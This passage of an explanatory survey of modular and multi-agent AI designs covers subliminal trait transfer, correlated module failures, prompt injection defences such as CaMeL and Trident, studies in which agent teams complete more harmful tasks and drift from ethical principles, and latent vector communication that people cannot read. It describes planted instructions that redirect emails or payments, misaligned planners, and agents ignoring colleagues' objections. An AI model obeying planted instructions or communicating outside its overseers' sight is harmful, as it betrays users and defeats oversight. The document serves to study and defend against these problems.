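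Later work found weaker transfer between models that don't share starting weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none out of 1,000 before training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined which shared origins matter. The study used Pythia, a family of small research models trained on the same text, and varied the starting weights and the order of that text. The table shows how often a student's new preference was stronger than every control student's, and the median gain in those cases.

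| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In a second family, OLMo, the researchers could also vary the text itself. Models that shared only the text showed slightly more transfer than models that shared only the starting weights (3.4 points against 2.1), and models that shared neither still showed some. In the Pythia models, much of the signal lay in how often the teacher wrote each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one drawn at the teacher's frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer survived, though a person reading such lists would have no reason to suspect anything.

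Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. The effect also mostly vanished when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the model's input, differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues found it without LoRA, but in a much smaller model. Ordinary prose may work better than numbers, since other experiments have passed preferences between model families through filtered text. Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters by training on a better counter's answers to general instructions.

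This matters for modules because developers routinely train models on text that other models wrote or selected. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced such dependencies through papers, code and datasets. Many were hard to see because they ran through an intermediate dataset, filter or teacher model, and even the systems' developers didn't know about some of them.

### What has to differ

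Modules need at least different starting weights to fail independently, but different weights alone are not enough. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, and those from different models at 0.59. Two modules adapted from one base model are therefore better counted as a single opinion, and they are also the most likely to pass traits to each other. Even with different models, a correlation of 0.59 means that thirty are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

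The data must differ too, and its origin matters as much as its content. A claim of separate training is weak if one module learned from the other's output, or if both learned from the same teacher model. How much fully separate data would help is unknown, because the models in these studies were trained on data that overlaps to an unknown degree. Knight and Leveson's students came from two universities and varied backgrounds and still made the same mistakes, which gives some reason for caution.

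Using a different developer is a poor substitute for either. Models from different developers usually have different starting weights, but the measured benefit ranges from modest to none. In the estimation study, small models from the same family were not detectably more alike than those from different families. For a safety claim, a record of where the weights and data came from matters more than the developer's name.

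Modules that check each other need overlapping tasks, but they can approach the same question in different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% if they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. A research assistant's checker could likewise recalculate the employment figures from raw statistics instead of rereading the article the writer used.

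Even with all of these differences, a safety claim requires measuring how often the modules fail together at the actual job. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial method for cases where nobody knows the right answers. They ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. The two statements can't both be true, so if both models accept both, they certainly share an error. The method misses consistent errors, such as when both models accept only the false statement.

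Independence is harder to test when failures are rare. If two modules each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one input in 100 million. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, testers would need to run about 300 million inputs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak.

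## A planning model kept apart from untrusted text

Some modular designs offer a guarantee that does not depend on their modules failing independently. They protect agents from prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. For example, an assistant summarising a mailbox might find a message with instructions to delete all the others.

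Language models are open to this attack because the user's request and the outside text reach them as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to resist it and build filters to detect it. The software developer Simon Willison, who named the attack, objects that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which ranks software security risks, still called the attack an "unresolved problem".

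### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. Everything that passes between them goes through a controller, which is ordinary software.

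Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to display $VAR2, without having received any of the email's text.

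Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as a set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text through. He also did not notice at the time that an attacker who cannot change what the assistant does may still change the data it uses.

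### One request, step by step

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* describes CaMeL, a system that closed much of this gap. Willison (2025) goes through the paper's main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

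The privileged model sees this request and nothing else. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. Simplified, the program looks like this:

```
notes    = find_recent_meeting_notes()
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
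send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and gives them to the quarantined model, which must return each answer in a set format, such as an email address.

The interpreter also attaches tags to every value, which CaMeL calls capabilities. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. They follow the data through the program, so a value z computed from x and y inherits the sources of both:

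sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y).

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a human-written rule for that tool. The rule for sending email might require a trusted recipient. Here the address came from the notes, which other people can edit. If the address matches a contact the user already trusts, the interpreter allows the email. Otherwise it blocks the call or prompts the user to approve it.

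Suppose someone has planted an instruction in the notes. The instruction cannot add a line to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the notes were opened. It can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address in place of Bob's, but that address carries the same tag and fails the same rule. If the attacker changes the document's name instead, a rule can stop the program from sending a private file to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

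### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, with attackers' instructions planted in the tools' output. In late 2026, two groups outside Google DeepMind ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, using the rules CaMeL's developers had written for these tasks. *Trident* (2026) used two large commercial models, and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) used 15 open-weight models, most of them small.

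| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (*Trident*) | 82.5% | 42.3% | 34.1% | 0% | 1.2 cents, rising to 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Trident*) | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 0% | 5.3 cents, rising to 7.6 |
| Average of 15 open models (Xu and colleagues) | 59.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 28,000 tokens, rising to 94,000 |

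The security is excellent, but the agents complete only about half as many tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became no measurably safer, since it already resisted these particular attacks without help. On a harder set of tasks in the same study, however, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model.

Much of the loss comes from the rules. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its rules switched on. In the *Trident* test, any refusal ended the run, whereas a real user could have approved a harmless call. FIDES is a related design whose released version runs on Microsoft's framework for building agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 38.1% of the tasks when it could not ask for approval and 84.5% when it could ask and the user always agreed.

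CaMeL's developers warn, however, that too many approval requests can cause user fatigue, in which people start agreeing to everything. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules.

The rest of the loss depends on how well the model plans. Among the small models, up to 68% of the plans never produced a runnable program. Stronger models do better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and switched the rules off, leaving only the separation of planning from reading. Protecting each agent with CaMeL cut the share of tasks GPT-4.1 completed from 78.4% to 38.1%, but GPT-5.5's share fell only from 86.6% to 73.2%.

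### Where the guarantee comes from

CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted text cannot introduce an action that the plan does not contain. This guarantee depends on what the interpreter allows to pass between the planner and the reader, and depends little on their being two models. In both groups' tests, the same model played every role, and the guarantee would hold even if the copies shared every weakness. *Trident* accordingly treats all of its models as untrusted and proves its guarantees only for the checking program.

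Xu and colleagues measured the difference with their own design, CapLite. It fixes its list of actions before reading anything, and a checking program then allows a recipient, amount or destination only if the user stated or confirmed it. In the example above, CapLite would have to ask the user about Bob's address, which appears only in the notes. Across eight models, 1,258 of 7,432 attacks succeeded against undefended agents. Dividing the work as CapLite does, but without the checking program, reduced that number to 106, and adding the program reduced it to zero.

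Garby and colleagues go further and argue that tracking the flow of information makes a built-in split between two models unnecessary. A program can get the same isolation from one model by opening a separate conversation for the untrusted text and discarding that conversation afterwards, as long as every value keeps its label.

They also found gaps in CaMeL's own tracking. The interpreter labels a variable when the program assigns it a new value. If a secret determines whether that assignment happens, a variable that keeps its old value also reveals something about the secret, but it is still labeled public. Another gap is in the ordinary code outside the interpreter that restarts a failed run. Whether a run failed can depend on a secret, so repeated runs can reveal the secret bit by bit.

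CaMeL has no proof that would have exposed these gaps. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels hold for every program written in it. Roughly, if two inputs differ only in what an observer is not allowed to see, the observer gets the same results with the same probabilities, except that one run may fail to finish. The same theorem covers the influence of untrusted text on trusted results. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

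The guarantee can also fail when people connect several protected agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL. An orchestrator directed one agent that searched a database and another that sent notifications. The orchestrator's program put text from the database into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the untrusted text directly, and an instruction planted in the text made the agent send private data to an outsider.

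Their fix splits the channel into one part for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the receiving planner cannot see the data. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time against unprotected teams and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. None succeeded with the split channel, but it reduced task completion further, from 73.2% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5.

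### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A planner that must finish before the email is opened cannot adapt its plan to the email's contents. In an example from *Trident*, a manager forwards a user a caterer's message containing an invoice and a few requests, and the user asks the assistant to carry out whatever requests it contains. No one can write that plan in advance, and a planted request to pay a different account looks much like the real ones.

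Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a plan that depends on the text the system reads, so the benchmark makes fixed plans look more useful than they are. On a new set of 45 tasks, nearly all of which have this dependence, CaMeL completed 7.4% with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, even without an attack. In almost half of the GPT-4.1 runs, CaMeL's rules blocked a harmless tool call because it depended on untrusted data.

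*Trident* relaxes the isolation by a measured amount. The planner may put questions to the quarantined model while it works, but it sees an answer only if the possible answers form a fixed list. Everything else stays sealed, as in Willison's pattern. An answer chosen from k options costs log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no question costs 1 bit and a choice among three known suppliers about 1.6. The administrator sets a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as a failed call. With everything else held fixed, an attacker who controls all the untrusted text can then produce at most

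2^(β+σ)

different sequences of visible actions. A separate model writes the rules for each task without seeing any untrusted text, and an administrator's fixed rules limit what even the user can approve.

With these changes, the system completed 54–74% of the new tasks while under attack, depending on the model. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and at most 4.8% succeeded when the user approved everything. The system needed about one approval per run and cost 10 to 24 cents, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for an undefended agent.

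The budgets contributed little to these results. They were too high to stop any run, and typical runs used 19 to 26 bits on answers alone, which allows between half a million and 67 million sequences. The protection came from the sealed text, the rules and the user's decisions. Tasks in which the text determines which actions to take remained hard, with only 22–41% completed under attack. For a request as open as "do what this email says", no rule can always distinguish the user's intentions from the attacker's.

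Planning ahead can still work to a degree for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a plan in advance, with branches for what might appear there. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when it had five attempts at each task, but only 28% with a single attempt.

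### Harms the guarantee does not cover

An attacker can still choose which of the planner's branches the agent follows. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, deceptive elements on a web page misled the model that reads the screen, and the agent followed a legitimate branch of its plan to the wrong website. Having a second, different model check the screen did not reliably prevent this.

The guarantee also doesn't cover false content in a permitted field. If the user asks for a summary of a report, a planted sentence can make the summary wrong without triggering any forbidden action. Xu and colleagues likewise leave the text of messages unconstrained, so a message can reach the right person with the wrong contents. Isolation can also hide ordinary mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for a different machine or period from the one requested, and the plan continued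 because the planner had no access to the data.

The planner itself could be misaligned, which is a more serious gap for anyone who hopes that separation will control an AI with harmful goals. These systems defend against outsiders who write untrusted text, but the privileged model still writes the plan. If that model pursued a harmful goal, the interpreter would run its program, and only the rules on tool calls would limit the damage. For example, a rule that permits payments of up to $5,000 to a known supplier would also permit a payment that isn't owed.

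People can at least inspect the written plan before it is carried out. Nikolaou and colleagues automated part of this inspection. Their program maps every path the plan could take and checks each one against rules about the order of events, such as a rule that the agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives it as a counterexample and has to revise the plan. This check can stop a harmful plan before it starts, whatever led the planner to write it, but only if somebody has written a rule that the plan breaks.

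## The same model tested alone and in teams

CaMeL guards against outsiders but does little when the user asks for something harmful. The usual defence against such a user is safety training, which teaches the model to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Dividing the work could weaken that defence, as in the example of the search for the former partner. In 2026, several research groups measured this effect by comparing single models with teams.

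### Thirteen arrangements

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They adapted three existing collections of harmful tasks, in which a malicious user asks an agent to do something in a web browser (100 tasks), write a program (160) or operate a desktop computer (44). They also gave the agents 42 to 50 ordinary tasks of each kind. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so they were separate only in how they were used. None of their instructions mentioned safety, so every refusal came from the model's training.

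The researchers recorded four outcomes. A system could refuse while planning, refuse after the planner had handed out the work, carry out at least one harmful action without finishing, or complete the harmful task.

The thirteen arrangements differ in how the agents divide the work, who can pass work to whom, and how much of the team's past activity each agent can see. Teams of four specialists had one of three layouts:

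- In a star, an orchestrator receives the user's request and sends instructions to the specialists, who never contact each other. Each browser specialist can do only one kind of thing, such as clicking or filling in forms. It starts every job with an empty context, so it sees the user's request only if the orchestrator pastes it in.
- In a chain, there is no orchestrator. The specialists work in a fixed order, and each receives the previous one's output. For code, the order is design, writing, review and testing.
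- In a mesh, there is no orchestrator either, and any specialist can hand work directly to any other.

The table shows how often GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed the harmful task.

| Environment | Alone | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

Teams did worse than the single agent in eight of the nine comparisons, but no layout was the safest everywhere. The star, which isolates its specialists most, was the most dangerous layout for browser tasks and the least dangerous team layout for the other two kinds. The chain did worst on code, where it refused only 8% of requests at the planning stage. Hagag and colleagues suggest that its sequence resembles ordinary engineering work, so a harmful request looks like a legitimate specification by the time it reaches the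 later agents.

The desktop figures are weak evidence because they represent 2, 4, 7 and 6 tasks out of 44. Small differences elsewhere also mean little, because language models judged the outcomes, and after a first round of corrections the researchers still found errors in 7% of the records they rechecked. Such errors could explain the drop from 10% to 7%, but the rise from 10% to 31% in the browser is too large for that.

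### Where the refusals went

In the simplest team, a planner hands its plan to one executor that can perform every kind of action. This team completed fewer harmful browser tasks than the single agent did. The sharp rise came only in teams with specialists. Teams with two specialists completed 38% of the tasks, those with three completed 27%, and those with four completed 31%. On code, even the simplest team was less safe than the single agent.

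| GPT-4o | Refused while planning | Refused later | Partly carried out | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, alone | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Browser, one executor | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Browser, star with four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% |
| Code, alone | 84.4% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| Code, one executor | 53.1% | 11.9% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| Code, star with four specialists | 25.6% | 31.9% | 25.0% | 17.5% |

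Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to a gap in responsibility. The orchestrator splits up the task without checking whether it is safe, and the specialists see only harmless fragments, so no agent judges the whole task.

The browser results fit the first half of this explanation well. Of the 55 requests that got past the orchestrator, the browser specialists stopped only two. The code specialists refused about 43% of the requests that reached them, probably because an instruction to write part of a program reveals more of its purpose than an instruction to click a button.

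The second half is too strong, since the orchestrator still refused 45% of the browser requests. But an orchestrator with a single executor refused 94% of the same requests, and both orchestrators had read the user's full request, so missing information cannot be the only cause of the extra harm. One possible reason is that the orchestrator is told to pick a specialist and specify the exact next action, which may make the model focus on how to carry out the task instead of its purpose.

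The experiments with shared memory also suggest that missing context is not the main problem. When the researchers let every agent see the whole team's past actions, observations and reasoning, the share of harmful tasks completed in the browser star went from 31% to 33%, and later refusals stayed at 2%. On code, the share completed rose in the star (17.5% to 23.8%) and fell in the mesh (20.6% to 15.0%). In the desktop mesh it rose from 13.6% to 18.2%, a difference of two tasks. An agent whose job is to fill in one field may not use the extra information to judge the whole request.

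### What the mesh comparison leaves open

The agents in the mesh communicated directly, but they also saw the user's whole goal, were each responsible for the whole task, and had no orchestrator. The mesh's low browser figure therefore doesn't show that direct communication is safer than isolation. Hagag and colleagues attribute the mesh's many refusals to its agents' view of the goal. To isolate the effect of direct communication, researchers would need to test a mesh whose agents see only fragments, or a star whose specialists all see the user's request.

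The mesh was also less useful, completing 34 of the 42 ordinary browser tasks, compared with 39 for the single agent and 41 for the star. Shared memory helped its agents work together and raised that number to 41. It did not make them noticeably more dangerous, at least in the browser, where the rate of harmful completions barely changed, at 8%.

A developer who tested only ordinary browser tasks would have chosen the star, even though it completed three times as many harmful tasks as the single agent. On ordinary coding tasks, the star scored lower than the single agent, at 48% compared with 58%. GPT-4o completed almost none of the ordinary desktop tasks in any arrangement, so those results are no help in judging the balance between usefulness and safety.

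### Models that keep refusing

The choice of model mattered more than the layout. GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model, completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement. It completed none of the harmful code tasks in most arrangements, and its highest rate was 1.2%, in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7% in the browser. Two open-weight models completed far more harmful tasks. With two specialists, Qwen3-VL's completion rate rose from 9% to 40%, and Llama 70B's from 27% to 42%.

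GPT-5.4 had two exceptions. On the desktop, it completed five of the 44 harmful tasks (11.4%) alone and seven (15.9%) in the simplest team. It completed only three with four specialists, so dividing the work further did not increase the number. The second exception was in the browser, when the planner wrote a detailed list of actions for one executor. GPT-5.4 completed just 3% of the tasks there, but the completion rate alone makes this arrangement look safer than it was. The team carried out part of another 25% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 refused only 61% of requests at the planning stage, compared with 93% when it worked alone.

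A model that recognises harm from partial information can therefore resist most of the effect. This helps developers who want to stop misuse, but it does not settle the dispute between Drexler and Yudkowsky. The danger in these experiments came from the user, and the models had no harmful goals of their own, as far as anyone knows. Separation could make misuse easier and still make it harder for a group of misaligned models to coordinate.

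### Three changes that usually come together

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) also found teams to be less safe. Models that operate computers completed harmful tasks more often inside multi-agent frameworks than alone, and the paper calls this "a fundamental flaw of the multi-agent system itself".

That conclusion may be too broad. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, point out that several things change when a request passes through a planner to an executor. The request may reach the executor worded as routine work. The planner may have refused it or broken it into steps. The executor may also be told in its instructions that the planner has already approved the task.

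They measured these changes one at a time on 30 harmful scenarios, with three attempts each. Let C₁ be the share of attempts in which the executor complies with an openly harmful request, and C₂ the share when the same request sounds routine. C₃ is the share when the executor receives the planner's version as an ordinary message, and C₄ the share when it also learns that the planner has approved the task. The total effect is then

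C₄ − C₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + (C₃ − C₂) + (C₄ − C₃).

The table gives each term in percentage points.

| Executor | Routine wording | Planner's output | Stated approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +21.1 | −23.3 | +2.2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.8 | 0 | −16.7 | −8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +14.4 | +4.5 | +11.1 | +30.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +14.4 | −8.9 | +15.6 | +21.1 |

GPT-4o-mini appears unaffected by working in a team only because two large effects cancel out. When its planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused, GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3% of cases. When the planner wrote out steps, GPT-4o-mini complied in 78.6%, compared with 64.4% when it received the routine wording directly. Gemini was the safest of the four models when it got the open request, but its compliance rose the most in a team. A developer who tests each model only on its own could therefore choose an unsafe executor.

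A simple change to the executor's instructions can fix part of the problem. Compliance fell sharply when Liu and colleagues told the executor to evaluate the task independently instead of telling it that the planner had validated the task. This should help most when the executor receives enough of the task to judge it, which specialists in a star usually don't.

The measurements are rough. The main experiment used small models that wrote text but operated no tools. The researchers also supplied the routine wording themselves, so the experiment did not measure how often planners disguise a request unprompted. The automatic judge's compliance rates were 13 to 28 points higher than those of two other judges, though all three ranked the conditions in the same order.

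### Teams without a malicious user

Dividing the work can also cause harm that nobody intends. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, compares a single model with a team of agents running on the same model across twelve business tasks. In ten tasks, the system acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, it developed software for recommending news articles and for deciding which hospital patients should receive treatment for sepsis. In each task, the business goal conflicted with other people's interests, but the agents had no instructions to behave badly.

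On the consulting tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than the single model for business value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.48 lower for following Anthropic's published principles. The single model refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference in the principles score. A language model gave these scores, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72.

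The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their work without considering those concerns. Some of the narrow agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to those colleagues. In the news task, single agents usually added fixed safeguards against misinformation, but teams almost never did. In one run, an agent that had built a balanced ranking system approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation.

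These agents could talk to each other, but the objections they received had no effect because no agent had the job of acting on them. The agents did not collude, and the outcome could happen without any of them planning it. Shen and colleagues also tested 90 versions of the consultancy, varying its size, its structure and who could email whom. The gap between teams and single agents depended little on any of these.

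Adding reviewers did not close the gap either. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that supervising models can share the biases of the agents they watch and fail along with them. Their paper is theoretical, but the studies of correlated failure make the warning plausible.

Using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, helped more. The difference in principles shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task because the newer model improved the single agent and the team equally. Shen and colleagues mostly found no such difference for two GPT models. GPT-4.1 already scored low when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send their emails in the right format.

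### Information that goes missing

Teams also lose information on tasks that raise no ethical question. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types, in three groups: faulty system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

Three of the types most directly concern missing information. An agent withholds something another agent needs (0.85% of failures), loses track of the earlier conversation (2.8%), or fails to ask when an instruction is unclear (6.8%). In one example, a supervising agent tries to log in to a phone account with the wrong kind of username. The agent responsible for the phone knows the required format but does not mention it, and the supervisor does not ask, so the login keeps failing.

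Together these three types make up only about a tenth of the failures. Cemri and colleagues improved success by 9.4% in one test and 15.6% in another by redesigning the team, which suggests that part of the problem is how people organise the agents.

Counting failures does not show whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models on six sets of ordinary tasks. They gave every arrangement the same tools and a similar amount of computation, so a team could not do better just by using more computation. One of their teams comes close to full isolation, because its agents never communicate and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.

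| Arrangement | Average success, all tasks | Financial analysis | Planning in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Isolated agents | 37.0% | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Agents under an orchestrator | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Agents in direct contact | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Orchestrator and direct contact | 45.2% | 60.4% | 34.6% |

Communication roughly made up for the loss caused by dividing the work, but on average the teams that communicated did no better than a single agent. Results varied widely by task. Financial analysis splits naturally into news, company filings and operations, and even the isolated agents beat the single agent at it. In the Minecraft planning game, each step depends on the previous one, and every team did worse than the single agent.

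The researchers also counted how often an agent failed to use facts that had come up earlier. The rate was 24.1% among isolated agents, 11.2% among agents in direct contact and 8.3% under an orchestrator. The rate for single agents ranged from 15.8% to 25.2%, so isolation removed the chance for another agent to correct this error but did not create it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that isolated agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not failure rates. Isolated teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63.0% against 53.4%), and the amplification figure did not significantly predict success once the analysis included other measures of coordination.

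The isolated team is also a weak version of modular isolation, because it only joins the agents' answers together. A program that compared the answers or took a vote could catch some of the errors this lets through, but it could not supply a fact that one agent needed halfway through its work.

Supplying such facts by message takes time. A single agent needed 7 turns on average to finish a task, while agents in direct contact needed 26 and those under an orchestrator needed 28. Because the total computation was fixed, every message left less computation for the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that models could avoid much of this overhead by sharing their internal states directly instead of communicating in words.

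## Models that exchange internal vectors instead of text

In latent communication, as researchers call it, one model passes another its hidden states or similar vectors, and the receiver continues computing from them. This is the most direct form of communication between modules, but people cannot read the vectors.

### Two networks trained through their channel

Early work trained the agents and their communication channel together. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues gave small neural networks tasks in which each agent saw only part of the situation and all agents received the same reward. In most of the tasks, an agent could send one bit at a time, and the bits had no preset meaning.

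In the first version, RIAL, sending a message is an action like any other. If the team's reward goes up after a message, training makes that message more likely. No gradients pass between agents, so each agent learns only from its own errors. But a useful message earns nothing until the receiver knows how to use it. Suppose two agents each see a random 0 or 1, and the second agent must choose an action that depends on both numbers. It wins 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Until the agents share a code, every message earns 0 on average, so the sender has nothing to learn from.

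In the second version, DIAL, the sender's output connects directly to the receiver's input during training, and the message is an ordinary number instead of a bit. The receiver's loss L_B depends on the message m, which depends on the sender's weights θ_A, so the training program can compute

∂L_B/∂θ_A = (∂L_B/∂m) · (∂m/∂θ_A).

Training now uses the receiver's mistakes to calculate how the sender should change its message. The same calculation trains successive layers within one network, so training treats the two agents as a single network, whether or not they still count as two systems. After training, a program rounds every message to 0 or 1.

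One task came from a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day, one randomly chosen prisoner visits a room with a light switch, and one of them must correctly announce when everyone has been there. With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found the best strategy, but DIAL found it faster when the agents shared their weights. With four, RIAL agents with separate weights did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. In another task, each agent had to use four one-bit messages to work out which handwritten digit the other saw. RIAL failed to learn this, while DIAL reached the best possible score.

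People could still work out what the DIAL agents had learned to send. Foerster and colleagues sampled a thousand games and found that, after the second day, the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited the room. They could also read the agents' binary code for the ten digits. This was possible because the channel carried only one bit at a time when the trained agents ran, even though far more information had passed through it during training.

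*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) sorts later work by the same distinction between channels that agents learn from rewards and channels that pass gradients. The teams that Feng and colleagues trained on a shared reward belong to the first group because their members write text, and picking one token at a time blocks the gradient.

### Connecting finished models

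Most recent methods connect language models that are already trained. The simplest is activation sharing, which Ramesh and Li (2025) describe in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*. Model A processes its prompt, and a program copies A's hidden state for the last token after layer 26. Model B processes its own prompt through the same layer. The program then replaces B's hidden state for its last token with A's, and B continues from there to write the answer. This requires no training, but if the two models represent things very differently, developers can use about 3,000 ordinary sentences to train a matrix that converts A's vectors into B's format.

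Other methods pass on much more. When a language model reads a text, each layer stores two vectors per token, a key and a value. When processing later tokens, the model uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to retrieve information from them. This store, called the KV cache, serves as the model's working memory.

Cache-to-Cache, which Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of that name, merges the caches of two different models. Both models read the same question. For each layer n of the receiver, a small network called a fuser, Fₙ, takes the receiver's cache Cₙ and the cache Sₙ from a matching layer of the sender, and adds a correction:

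new cache = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ).

A trained gate controls whether the correction is applied at each layer. Developers keep the weights of both language models fixed and train only the fusers and gates, on 500,000 general examples, to make the receiver better at predicting the correct response. In one pairing of very small models, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write a message, while merging the caches took 0.09 seconds.

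LatentMAS, the system in Zou, Qiu and colleagues' *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), needs no training at all, because its agents all run on the same model. In one arrangement, they act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question but does not pick a token after each step. Instead, its last hidden state h becomes its next input, after a conversion

e = h · Wₐ.

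The system calculates the matrix Wₐ once, from the model's existing tables for turning tokens into vectors and hidden states into tokens. After some 40 to 80 steps, the system passes the planner's whole KV cache to the critic. The critic places it in front of its own cache and continues, and only the solver writes text.

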